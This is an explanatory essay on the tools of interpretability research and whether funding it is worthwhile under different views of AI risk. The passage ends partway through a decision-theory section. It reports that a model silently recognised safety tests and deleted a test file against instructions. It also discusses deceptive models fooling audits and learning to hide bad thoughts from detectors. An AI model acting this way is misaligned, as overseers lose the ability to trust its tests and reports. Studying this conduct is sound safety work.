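# Interpretability research as an investment under different views of AI risk

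## What interpretability research is, and how views of AI risk differ

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numbers a computer adjusts until the function does some task well. Such networks run chatbots, image classifiers and many other systems. Researchers have looked inside them since the 1980s, often out of scientific curiosity. More recently, the work has also drawn staff and money because people who worry about AI want to check more than a system's answers. Those people disagree on whether AI will remake the world within ten years or spread as gradually as electricity did, yet many of them say that interpretability deserves funding. How much that agreement matters depends on what each of them means by "interpretability" and how much spending they have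 in mind.

### Why a trained network is opaque

A programmer writes the rules of a tax calculator, and other programmers can read them, but nobody writes the rules of a neural network. The network's basic unit, the neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The numbers that neurons produce as the network processes an input are called activations. Each layer of neurons feeds the next, and the last layer produces the output, which in a language model is a probability for each possible next fragment of text.

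Training sets the weights. A program feeds in an example, expresses the error of the output as a single number called the loss, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the examples, the loss and the step size, but the procedure alone sets the weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten (2026), describes the models as "grown, not built", a phrase common among researchers.

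Anyone who holds the file can therefore read every weight and record every activation, but the numbers have no labels. Early researchers hoped to find one neuron per concept, and they did find some neurons that tracked quotation marks or line length. But many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Alexander gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so no neuron has a meaning on its own. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million such pairs, so pairs could represent far more concepts than single neurons could, but examining neurons one at a time would not reveal them. Researchers call a pattern in the activations a feature if it stands for something a person can name. The superposition hypothesis, which is still being tested, is that networks fit in more features than they have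 neurons by overlapping them.

### One representation and the tools that read it

One feature, a language model's representation of something like "this is a test", is enough to show how the main tools work. Developers test a model by staging situations in which it could misbehave. If the model represents a situation as staged, its good behavior may be weak evidence of how it will behave in real use, so testers would like to know when this representation is present.

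A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The outputs include the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If the model writes "this looks like an evaluation", a reader can see that it suspects a test. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on testing by the model's developer, Anthropic, describes a case in which nothing the model wrote suggested that it had classed the scene as a test. The testers cast the model as a shopping assistant on a criminal marketplace, and a simulated user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and its written reasoning discussed the real stakes of nuclear proliferation.

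White-box methods also examine a model's internals. In the uranium case, Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, a model it had trained to turn activations into short English descriptions. The descriptions included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, and gives weight to a concept only when it appears consistently across the descriptions.

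A linear probe is simpler. It is a classifier trained on activations to detect one concept. Anthropic built one from pairs of prompts that described the same situation, one with an explicit framing such as "this is a test" and one without. The researchers averaged the activations over each group and subtracted:

direction = average activation with the framing − average activation without it

Suppose a network has three neurons, and their average activations are (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) with the framing and (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) without it. The direction is the difference, (0.8, 0, 0.4). To score a new input, a researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching entry in the direction and adds the results. An input with activations (0.7, 0.9, 0.3) scores 0.68, and one with (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.16. The second neuron is highly active in both inputs but does not affect either score, because its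 average was the same with and without the framing. The researcher then picks a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. The arithmetic is the same in real models, which have thousands of dimensions.

A probe's accuracy depends on its training pairs, so one built from prompts that announce a test may miss the model's response to a scene that merely looks contrived. Anthropic found its own probe "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer, so the headline figures in the system card rest on the verbalizer and on a grader that searched the model's text. After Anthropic removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation, 7.6 percent of the model's turns showed awareness of a test in some form, mostly unwritten, while 9.4 percent were ambiguous and 83.0 percent showed no sign. The rate was higher when counted by conversation, with 28.7 percent containing at least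 some unwritten awareness. As a check, Anthropic ran the same analysis on about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work by its staff and found the signal in seven. The tool therefore does not flag everything, but staff coding sessions are much less dramatic than the staged scenarios, and Anthropic concedes that false alarms could be more common in real situations with higher stakes. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, also showed significant rates of test awareness that its text did not always reveal.

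Probes need a researcher who already knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a list of concepts. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them:

activation ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Training rewards a close match and penalises the use of many entries at once, so most strengths are zero for any given input. Researchers then look at the texts that switch an entry on and give it a name. The method is attractive because it can reveal things they did not expect, but it can also miss what they are looking for. In one training episode, Mythos Preview deleted a test file after an instruction not to modify any test files. The verbalizer produced phrases such as "grading will check this", while Anthropic's SAE showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules and none for awareness of a grader.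 Anthropic suspects that its dictionary was too small. The verbalizer may instead have invented the references to grading, and this episode alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

All of these tools show that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To find that out, researchers intervene. In activation steering, they add a direction to the activations or subtract it, and watch how the model behaves. When Anthropic subtracted directions linked to test awareness from an early version of Mythos Preview, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by helping users with harmful requests. Deception and power-seeking changed little. Random directions, used as a control, had smaller effects or none distinguishable from chance. This is evidence that the representation affects the model's behaviour. Even the altered version misbehaved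 less than two earlier Claude models did unaltered.

The most detailed kind of explanation is a circuit, a set of connected components or features that together compute a behaviour. In the test example, the circuit would lead from odd details in the prompt, through the "this is a test" feature, to a more cautious reply. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that explains behaviour through such internal representations and computations. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model chooses a single fragment of text, and that behaviour unfolding over a long reply is much harder to trace.

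### What people mean when they agree to fund it

Two people can both endorse "interpretability" and want quite different things.

The most ambitious aim is full reverse-engineering, a causal account of everything a network computes, complete enough to predict what it will do in untried situations. In the test example, a full account would reveal every way the model tells a test from real use. It could also support the claim that a model lacks some capability, which behavioural tests can never establish. Hopes for this rose after 2023, when researchers extracted their first large dictionaries of features. Alexander describes how those hopes sank over the next two years as different teams produced conflicting maps of the same model.

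A more modest programme builds partial tools for one task at a time. A developer who wants to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested can use a probe without knowing how the rest of the network works. Such a tool is worth using if it does the task better or with fewer resources than the alternative, which is often a black-box method. Barez and colleagues call this research orientation "pragmatic", as distinct from "ambitious", and observe that the field has largely assumed rather than tested that understanding a model helps make it safer.

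Some methods explain a model's output to users and to people affected by a decision. The best known, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A lender might use one to tell an applicant that two missed payments counted most against the loan. In the uranium scene, such a method might highlight the words "darknet marketplace". It would not show that the model had combined them into "this is a test", because input attribution identifies which inputs matter but doesn't explain the computation between input and output. These methods take few resources to run and are widely used. Their reliability remains a concern because different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some give much the same explanation whatever the model's weights are.

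A grant for any of these could be labeled interpretability research. Success at one is weak evidence that the others will succeed, since a good detector of test awareness does little to advance full reverse-engineering and doesn't help the loan applicant.

### Four views of AI risk

The **normal-technology view** is named after *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its large effects to arrive over decades, because products, workplaces and laws change slowly. They believe that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that their forecast does not depend on capabilities ceasing to improve, so rapid progress on benchmarks is not in itself evidence against it. They expect AI to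 master most existing benchmarks in the next few years, but they also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many readers, including the journalist Derek Thompson, accept that the economic effects will be slow but reject the pair's calm about safety. Harm could come sooner than the economic effects because attackers need not wait for organisations to reform their workflows.

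The best-known statement of the **transformative view** is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published in 2025. They expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, and they think it more likely than not that superintelligence follows within the decade. They make their forecasts for "strong AGI", a system that can do virtually everything people can, equally well but faster and more cheaply. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), which the two camps wrote together, Kokotajlo put his median date for strong AGI at 2030, Larsen at 2033 and Lifland at 2035. All three dates were two to four years later than those they gave in the spring. They regard alignment, the problem of training AI systems to act in line with human values and expectations, as unsolved but perhaps solvable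 in time. They also consider it vital, because they expect other means of control to fail against systems much more capable than people. This is their clearest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, rejects six theses, including the claim that control suffices without alignment.

Holders of the **hard-alignment view** also expect superhuman AI, but see no hope of aligning it with any method now in prospect. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, made this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and said that governments should halt development of such systems. They do not commit to a date, and their expectations for the next ten years depend on whether governments stop the work. If governments don't,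 they expect that a company will at some point build something that nobody can steer. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar pair of outcomes, a slowdown or a radically strange future, and calls a deliberate stop the correct choice "until we know how to make it safe". This is milder than the hard-alignment view because it leaves open how long the learning would take.

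On the **present-harms view**, the risks that matter most are already here. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are among its best-known proponents. Their 2021 paper with two colleagues on the dangers of large language models covered biased training data, environmental damage and text that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell, an online journal, gives a typical list of "here-and-now harms": misinformation, deepfakes, labour displacement and environmental damage. Proponents make few forecasts about capability, and many regard talk of superintelligence as a distraction. Over ten years they expect the same harms on a larger scale, as firms and public agencies hand more decisions to error-prone, unaccountable systems. The view is compatible with the normal-technology one but differs in emphasis. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote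 mainly about present harms until 2025, when they turned to the medium term.

Events will not quickly show which view is right. In their joint essay, both camps agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world early that year would look much as it did when they wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that their view and that of *AI 2027* rest on incompatible accounts of how technology affects society, so a mixture of the two may be incoherent. They add that if their own view is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole. A funder who is unsure therefore has to ask what a project would be worth if each view were true, rather than simply adopt a position between them.

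### What counts as investment, and three claims about it

An investment in interpretability can consist of money, researchers, computing power or access to models. Money is the most visible. Alexander writes that "tens of millions of dollars" went into the mechanistic branch once the early results looked promising, a loose figure with no breakdown. Researchers may be scarcer than money, since someone who spends a year on circuits does not spend it on black-box tests. Computing power is needed because training an SAE on a large model means running that model over a great deal of text and storing its activations. Access matters because a company that sells its model over the internet usually shows customers the outputs but not the activations, so an outside group with money and staff may still be unable to run even a linear probe on the systems that matter most. A company can therefore make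 a real investment by opening its models to outsiders, even if it gives them no money.

With that in mind, three claims need separating. Take one view of risk, and measure costs and benefits in dollars.

- **The research is worth something on every view.** Whichever view is true, the work brings some benefit. This is a low bar, and a project can clear it while costing more than it returns.
- **It is worth more money on every view.** Whichever view is true, the next dollar, on top of what funders already spend, brings more than a dollar's benefit. Past successes do not show this, because the cheap discoveries may already be behind us, or because the field may be short of access and not of cash.
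- **It is the best use of money on at least one view.** If that view is true, the next dollar does more good here than in any rival use, such as better black-box tests, defences against misuse or a campaign for a halt.

The last claim does not imply the one before it. Interpretability could be the best purchase for someone with the transformative view and a waste of the next dollar for someone with another. "Robustly valuable" means worth its cost under every view a reasonable funder might hold, so evidence for the first claim alone cannot establish that. In their joint essay in Asterisk, the two camps call it "important to invest" in research on aligning AI and give mechanistic interpretability as one of four examples. They name no sum and do not rank the four, so the essay does not settle the second claim or address the third.

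## Why people with different views of risk want to understand neural networks

The case for interpretability depends on which danger worries a person. Guarding against a scheming superintelligence requires a tool that a clever model cannot fool. People concerned about unjust loan refusals need explanations that applicants can check.

### Catching a dangerous model before release

The best-known argument on the transformative view comes from Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic. Step by step, his argument runs as follows:

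1. Training determines how a model works inside, so nobody can predict its behaviour from its design.
2. Training may therefore produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power that nobody intended.
3. A deceptive model would behave well in tests, so tests of behaviour cannot rule the tendency out.
4. The tendency would leave traces in the model's internals that better tools could find. (Amodei leaves this step unstated.)
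5. AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.
6. Companies, academics and governments should therefore speed up interpretability, so that it matures before such systems go into use.

Amodei thinks behavioural tests may yield clues but no assurance, much like asking people whether they are terrorists. He also thinks the opacity of models has harmed the debate about risk. Because nobody can check whether a model is thinking deceitfully, people argue over theories that some find compelling and others laughable. Better tools for looking inside models could therefore be worth having even if they showed that the danger was small.

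Amodei wants a "brain scan" for models, a checkup likely to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, along with weaknesses that let users trick a model into breaking its rules. A developer would scan a model, retrain it to correct what the scan found, and scan it again, as a doctor repeats an MRI during treatment. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan for even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. That longer forecast is hard to reconcile with step 5. If the systems he fears arrive in 2027 and the scan isn't ready until 2032, it will come too late unless somebody delays the systems. Amodei recognizes this problem, and he supports export controls on chips partly because they might give democracies a lead of a year or two, some of which they could spend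 on interpretability. He adds that partial progress also helps, since each advance lets developers diagnose a little more.

Amodei's evidence of progress includes the more than 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so these features covered perhaps 3 percent of the total. He also describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some of them making good use of interpretability tools, but the exercise doesn't establish how much the tools helped. He acknowledges a commercial interest in the field, since Anthropic hopes interpretability will attract customers in industries that must explain their decisions.

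The idea of inspecting a model before release is older. Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, held it while leading an interpretability team at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), cautioning that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Olah mainly hoped that interpretability would give developers a "mulligan", a free second shot in golf. They would check what a model had learned and, if it had picked up a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, discard it and train another. To measure progress, his team played an "auditing game". One researcher altered a network, for instance so that it labelled any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague then had to identify the change by examining only the network's internals, not its mistakes.

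A developer can reduce risk by retraining whenever a model fails an audit. Suppose 100 training runs would produce 60 sound models and 40 dangerous ones, and the audit flags 36 of the dangerous models and none of the sound ones. Releasing the first model carries a 40 percent risk, while retraining until a model passes lowers the risk to 4 in 64, or about 6 percent. More retries will not lower it further, because every model that passes has the same chance of being one of the four dangerous models the audit misses. The audit may also miss a larger share of dangerous models if the developer adjusts training to pass it.

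Hubinger says the argument holds only as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools. This leaves a gap in the case for the brain scan, since a model that can fool its testers might also learn to fool their instruments. Hubinger has also questioned step 4. He argues that a deceptive model doesn't have to be planning any deception when someone looks inside it, just as a robot that cleans a factory doesn't need a plan for what to do in a jungle. The model might behave well whenever an overseer is present and form a harmful plan only when an opportunity arises.

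Olah's optimism also rested on a conjecture about how the difficulty of understanding models changes with scale. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder because, he suspected, they lack the capacity to form the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer until around human level, when they start to become alien. If he is right, the tools would work on the first human-level systems and might fail on their successors, although Hubinger thinks that AI assistance for the human inspector could delay this. Others, including Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), doubt that explanations can keep up with complexity at all. Stanford's Christopher Potts offers one reply in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*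 (2025), which he wrote for a meeting that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organised. He argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on studying. This is a good reason to try, but it does not show that researchers will succeed by any particular date.

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that reading internals was the realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but by 2025 he had changed his mind. He still thinks that a model's internal processes would be harder to fake than its answers. But he calls the usual argument for interpretability over behavioural tests an isolated demand for rigour, because people judge behavioural tests by their worst failures and don't hold interpretability to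 the same standard. Superposition and the errors of current tools rule out very confident conclusions even about a model that is hiding nothing. Nanda suggests a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough definition of "highly reliable". He doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing will reach that level for superintelligence without a breakthrough, though he says he cannot predict what large numbers of automated researchers might discover.

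Nanda nevertheless wants the research to continue, as one layer of protection among several. A second check is useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first. Two checks that each miss one dangerous model in five will together miss one in 25 if their errors are independent, but still one in five if both miss the same models. He also argues that tools which help with powerful systems short of superintelligence would justify the investment even if they later stopped working. This is a good argument that the research has some value on the transformative view, but a poor argument that it is the best investment. Nanda expects easier gains from monitoring a model's chain of thought.

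Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who trains newcomers to AI safety, had already compared interpretability with easier methods in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He went through Nanda's list of 20 proposed benefits and usually replied that other methods would work better. For example, Nanda had suggested that interpretability could help predict sudden gains in ability, such as the gain from induction heads, components that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Segerie replied that researchers could see this gain by tracking the loss and asking the model to copy random sequences, and that looking inside the model only explained it afterwards. He also rejected the idea of listing every feature in a model and checking the list for dangerous ones. He argued that a feature for guns could help a model recognise a weapon or help it do harm, and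 that dangerous abilities such as hacking come from combinations of harmless parts.

Segerie would rather detect deception by reading what models write. He expects the first AI capable of planning a catastrophe to need written reasoning to do it, and gives a set of hypotheses along these lines a probability of about 60 percent. Fabien Roger, who formulated the hypotheses, gave them 20 percent. In the uranium case, the model apparently recognised a test without writing that it had, which is some evidence against relying on written reasoning alone. The case does not refute Segerie's expectation, because noticing a test takes far less reasoning than planning a catastrophe.

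Segerie also complained about how many people were going into interpretability. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at one training programme for safety researchers were on the subject. He wrote before anyone had extracted a large dictionary of features from a commercial model, so his account of what the tools could do is out of date, but his question about what they add is still relevant.

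Potts defends the field against most criticisms but concedes much of this one. In August 2025, he wrote that he had no success story in safety to point to. His example was an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o absurdly flattering. Behavioural tests revealed the problem, informal analysis found the causes, and changes to training and to the model's standing instructions fixed it. As far as is publicly known, nobody used circuits or activations at any stage. Elsewhere in the same paper, Potts counts informal analysis as interpretability and credits it with major advances. By that broader definition, the GPT-4o fix would be a success story. He writes that if he were personally liable for a model's safety, he would rely on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. Anthropic's use of internal tools on Mythos Preview came eight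 months after his paper.

### Keeping ordinary systems under control

On the normal-technology view, safety depends mainly on safeguards outside the model, so interpretability research has to achieve much less to be worthwhile. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, the ability to change the world, and argue that people can stop even very capable systems from acquiring too much of it. They expect companies to give a system important work only after it has proved itself on less important work, because unreliable systems are bad for business and because regulators can require such testing.

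Their preferred controls come largely from older branches of engineering. A company that lets an AI agent pay its bills could give it access to only one account, log every payment, make transfers reversible for a day and cut the agent off if spending passes a limit. Auditors could review the logs, and a simpler, more reliable program could check each payment. None of these controls requires anyone to know how the agent chose whom to pay.

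Narayanan and Kapoor bring up model internals when they discuss deception, which they regard as an important but ordinary engineering problem. They write that one advantage defenders have is being able to examine the system's internals, and that the size of this advantage depends partly on "how much we invest in interpretability techniques". This endorses interpretability, but only in a parenthesis in a long essay. They include more research on AI risks in their list of policies that would help however AI develops, but they don't mention interpretability there. The research they say is missing, and ask for, includes work on how attackers actually use AI.

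One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own cases suggests a more definite use for interpretability. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors use to treat sepsis, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor expect better interpretability and auditing methods to catch more such errors. Ranking the inputs by influence might have been enough to catch this one, without reverse-engineering the model, provided that someone with medical knowledge read the ranking.

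Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Amodei more sharply about misuse. Amodei hopes that looking inside models might one day let developers block all jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to break its rules. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main problem is that the model lacks context. When a model drafts a persuasive email, nothing it receives shows whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. That information exists only in the attacker's other software, so even a complete account of the model would not reveal the sender's purpose. They would put the main defences in email filters and browser protections. Their objection is strong when an attacker can split a harmful project into innocent-looking tasks, but weaker when a single answer is dangerous in itself. In those cases, looking inside models could still help developers block misuse, as Amodei hopes.

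People who hold the normal-technology view, and expect AI to spread like electricity, also give more weight to ordinary returns on research that are unrelated to catastrophe. Potts lists several in reply to the charge that interpretability never improves anything. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new attribution method to design an image classifier that beat its rivals. Later, the discovery of induction heads led to better versions of state space models, an alternative to the design behind most chatbots. Careful study of how models keep track of word order helped make today's very long inputs possible. Some of these advances came from informal analysis, which Potts generously counts as interpretability, so they are weaker evidence for the value of circuits or sparse autoencoders.

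The claim that people can keep control of AI without solving alignment depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. If they are wrong, the logs and spending limits may fail to control the most capable systems, and the case for studying how neural networks work internally becomes much closer to Amodei's.

### What understanding could not do

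Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agrees with Amodei that behaviour can mislead. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he writes that a system able to plan strategically can choose its outputs to deceive the people checking it. He is equally doubtful about written reasoning, because he thinks words capture only the surface of thought. This doubt also counts against Segerie's alternative to interpretability.

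He does not conclude that interpretability would save anyone. When he wrote, researchers could graph which words a model attended to, but he pointed out that they could not use those graphs to find out whether it was planning to kill them. Better tools might let them find out. But he argues that researchers could know a moderately powerful system was planning murder and still not know how to build a more powerful one that wasn't.

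Amodei would answer with the cycle of scanning and retraining. Yudkowsky objects that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts teaches it both to have fewer bad thoughts and to make them harder to detect. Olah and his co-authors had suggested using interpretability to give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, but warned that the model might learn to fool the people inspecting it. Developers can reduce this risk by using the scan only to test a model after training, but if they retrain until a model passes, they are still selecting for whatever the scan misses.

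Yudkowsky also expects an advanced AI to think in concepts that have no human counterpart. Olah expects something similar, but only once AI reaches about human level. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how capable an AI can become before interpretability tools stop working. On the hard-alignment view, interpretability would solve the problem only if researchers could understand a mind more capable than their own, and then use that understanding to work out how to build a safe one. Yudkowsky thought such problems were beyond the AI safety field as it stood, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise.

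Yudkowsky also has a reply to the more modest hope that interpretability could provide a warning. Suppose DeepMind discovers that its system is plotting and refuses to run it. If Facebook's AI lab runs a similar system two years later, everyone still dies, only "with more dignity". This reply is convincing as long as nobody can stop Facebook. But Yudkowsky and Soares now want governments to halt the whole race, and if that were possible, clear evidence of a model plotting could help bring about the halt or keep it in place. *AGI Ruin* does not make this argument, but Amodei supplies a premise for it when he complains that the lack of definitive evidence makes it hard to rally support. There would still be other ways to persuade people. Segerie, who also wants to slow AI down, recommends several projects, including frightening demonstrations with existing models, which need no access to internals.

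### Decisions that people can contest

On the present-harms view, people need to be able to challenge the decisions that AI systems make about them. If a lender's software turns down a mortgage, or a court's software rates a defendant as likely to reoffend, that person needs to know what produced the result, and a judge or regulator needs to be able to check. An explanation that only sounds plausible can do harm. If it blames two missed payments when the applicant's postcode made the difference, the applicant will fix the wrong thing and the lender will avoid a question about discrimination. Interpretability research must therefore explain individual decisions faithfully, in terms that a non-specialist can use. Amodei recognises part of this need when he notes that the law requires explanations for mortgage decisions, which prevents lenders from using models they can't explain.

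Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 paper that for high-stakes decisions, researchers should build models that people can read instead of trying to explain ones they can't. Explanation methods typically build a simple approximation of a complicated model. If the approximation always matched the model, a lender could use it in place of the original. If it matches only 90 percent of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether they are among those affected. Rudin found that readable models are often just as accurate when the data come as a table of meaningful columns, though many researchers assume otherwise. In her best-known example, a few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use to predict reoffending.

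Money spent on Rudin's approach goes toward replacing opaque models instead of explaining them, and the approach doesn't work for every task. For example, if an employer uses a language model to sort job applications, nobody has a short list of rules that can assess a covering letter equally well. The employer must rely on an imperfect explanation, accept a decision without one, or leave the sorting to people.

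Readable models do not guarantee accountability either. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. When one of those systems harms someone, the obstacle may be a vendor that keeps its formula secret, an agency with no appeals process, or a prediction that nobody should have used to make the decision, rather than an inscrutable network. In such cases, funding lawyers or inspectors might help more than funding either kind of research.

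### Where the demands overlap

Few of these writers rank the possible products of interpretability research, so the table infers from their arguments how much each product would matter.

| Product | Transformative view | Normal-technology view | Hard-alignment view | Present-harms view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit for hidden dangerous tendencies | Central | One safeguard among many | A warning, useful if someone can enforce a halt | Little use |
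| Tool that finds ordinary errors and biases | Useful, but misses the main danger | Central to what they want from interpretability | Little use | Useful for auditors |
| Faithful reasons for a single decision | A side benefit | Helps regulated industries adopt AI | Little use | Central, unless a readable model can replace the opaque one |
| Complete account of an advanced network | Very valuable if it arrives in time | Unnecessary | Not enough without a way to build a safe system | Unnecessary |

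The most promising shared product is a tool that shows what a model relies on when it gives an answer. It could have shown that the sepsis predictor relied on antibiotics, and it might reveal that a lending model was using postcodes as a stand-in for race. Developers worried about deception would want it too, but they would need it to keep working when a model has learned to hide something. Meeting that requirement is the expensive part, and a funder with the normal-technology view has little reason to pay for it. Without it, though, the tool would give a funder with the transformative view only limited protection.

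The demands conflict on some matters. Soares has urged researchers to keep findings private if they could significantly speed up AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object to concentrating expertise in a few companies, partly because only those companies' staff would then have the access that safety research needs. They would welcome outside groups with open models and published methods, which Soares would in some cases consider dangerous. People divide in the same way over Potts's examples of interpretability improving models.

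Potts ends by advising the field to "diversify away from AI safety". He wants deeper theory, richer studies of things people care about and more concrete improvements to models, and he mentions the possibilities the research has opened up in linguistics and cognitive science. A field that took his advice might well be more useful to hospitals and model developers, but it would have fewer people working on deception, the problem for which Amodei urgently wants the research.

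## When an investment is robust across views: a worked example

A funder has to choose what to fund without knowing which view of AI risk is right. People in policy often look for "no-regrets" actions, which they would be glad to have taken however AI turns out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a September 2025 forum in the US Capitol that discussed such actions for the American government. Narayanan and Kapoor ask policymakers for robust policies, meaning ones that stay helpful, "or at least not harmful", if the main assumptions behind them prove wrong. Decision theory has more exact tests, and a project can pass one but fail another.

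### Three projects and three views

Suppose a funder has a fixed budget for AI and three ways to spend it. Each number below is the benefit of spending the whole budget on one project if the view at the top of the column is true. Benefits are in arbitrary units, before subtracting the cost. The numbers are made up to show how the tests work.

| Invented payoffs | Normal-technology view | Transformative view | Hard-alignment view |
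|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Reliability and resilience work | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Work to slow AI development | −2 | 2 | 8 |

Interpretability scores 8 under the transformative view because it might produce a working audit for hidden dangerous tendencies. It scores 3 under the normal-technology view for finding ordinary errors, and 1 under the hard-alignment view because a warning could help people who want a halt.

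Reliability and resilience work makes systems fail less often and helps society cope when they do, for example through incident reporting, early warnings and defences against known risks. Narayanan and Kapoor put such measures at the centre of their policy. They acknowledge that some ways of promoting resilience, such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The 0 is therefore for a funder who avoids those methods.

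Slowing AI has a negative payoff on the normal-technology view because it delays the benefits. Slowing it by limiting who may build it would also make many products depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses, a danger that Narayanan and Kapoor stress.

### Four tests, four answers

The least demanding test is whether an investment has a payoff above zero on every view. Interpretability passes, resilience work narrowly fails because it scores 0 on one view, though it does no harm, and slowing AI fails outright. Because the test leaves out cost, passing it supports only the claim that the research has some value on every view. If the same budget could do 2 units of good in an unrelated field, such as malaria prevention, then interpretability's 1 unit on the hard-alignment view is a poor return.

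One project weakly dominates another if it is at least as good on every view and better on at least one. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) report near-consensus that nobody should choose a dominated option when identifying it takes no effort. In the table, no project dominates any other, because each is the best on one view. Interpretability would dominate resilience work only if its payoff on the normal-technology view rose from 3 to 8. Dominitz and Manski think this situation is usual. They write that once the dominated options are gone, no single way of choosing among the rest is optimal, and the most anyone can offer is a reasonable one.

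Expected value is the usual next step. The funder gives each view a weight, its probability of being true, and adds up the weighted payoffs:

expected value = (weight₁ × payoff₁) + (weight₂ × payoff₂) + (weight₃ × payoff₃)

With a weight of one third on each view, interpretability scores 4.0, resilience work 3.7 and slowing AI 2.7. If the weights are instead 50 percent for the normal-technology view, 30 for the transformative view and 20 for the hard-alignment view, resilience work leads interpretability by 4.9 to 4.1. If the normal-technology view gets 20 percent and the hard-alignment view 50, slowing AI leads with 4.2. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a study of long-term planning from the policy research organisation RAND, recommends asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. In this example, starting from equal weights, the funder has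 to move only four percentage points from the transformative view to the normal-technology view for resilience work to overtake interpretability.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for AI policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but AI risk has neither a record of similar events nor an exact model. The estimates are therefore personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a strong reason not to rely on a lead of 4.0 over 3.7, but a less convincing one for ignoring probability altogether. A funder who thought the hard-alignment view almost certainly false would be foolish to give it as much influence as the others.

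Minimax regret needs no probabilities. Regret is the shortfall from the best option on a view:

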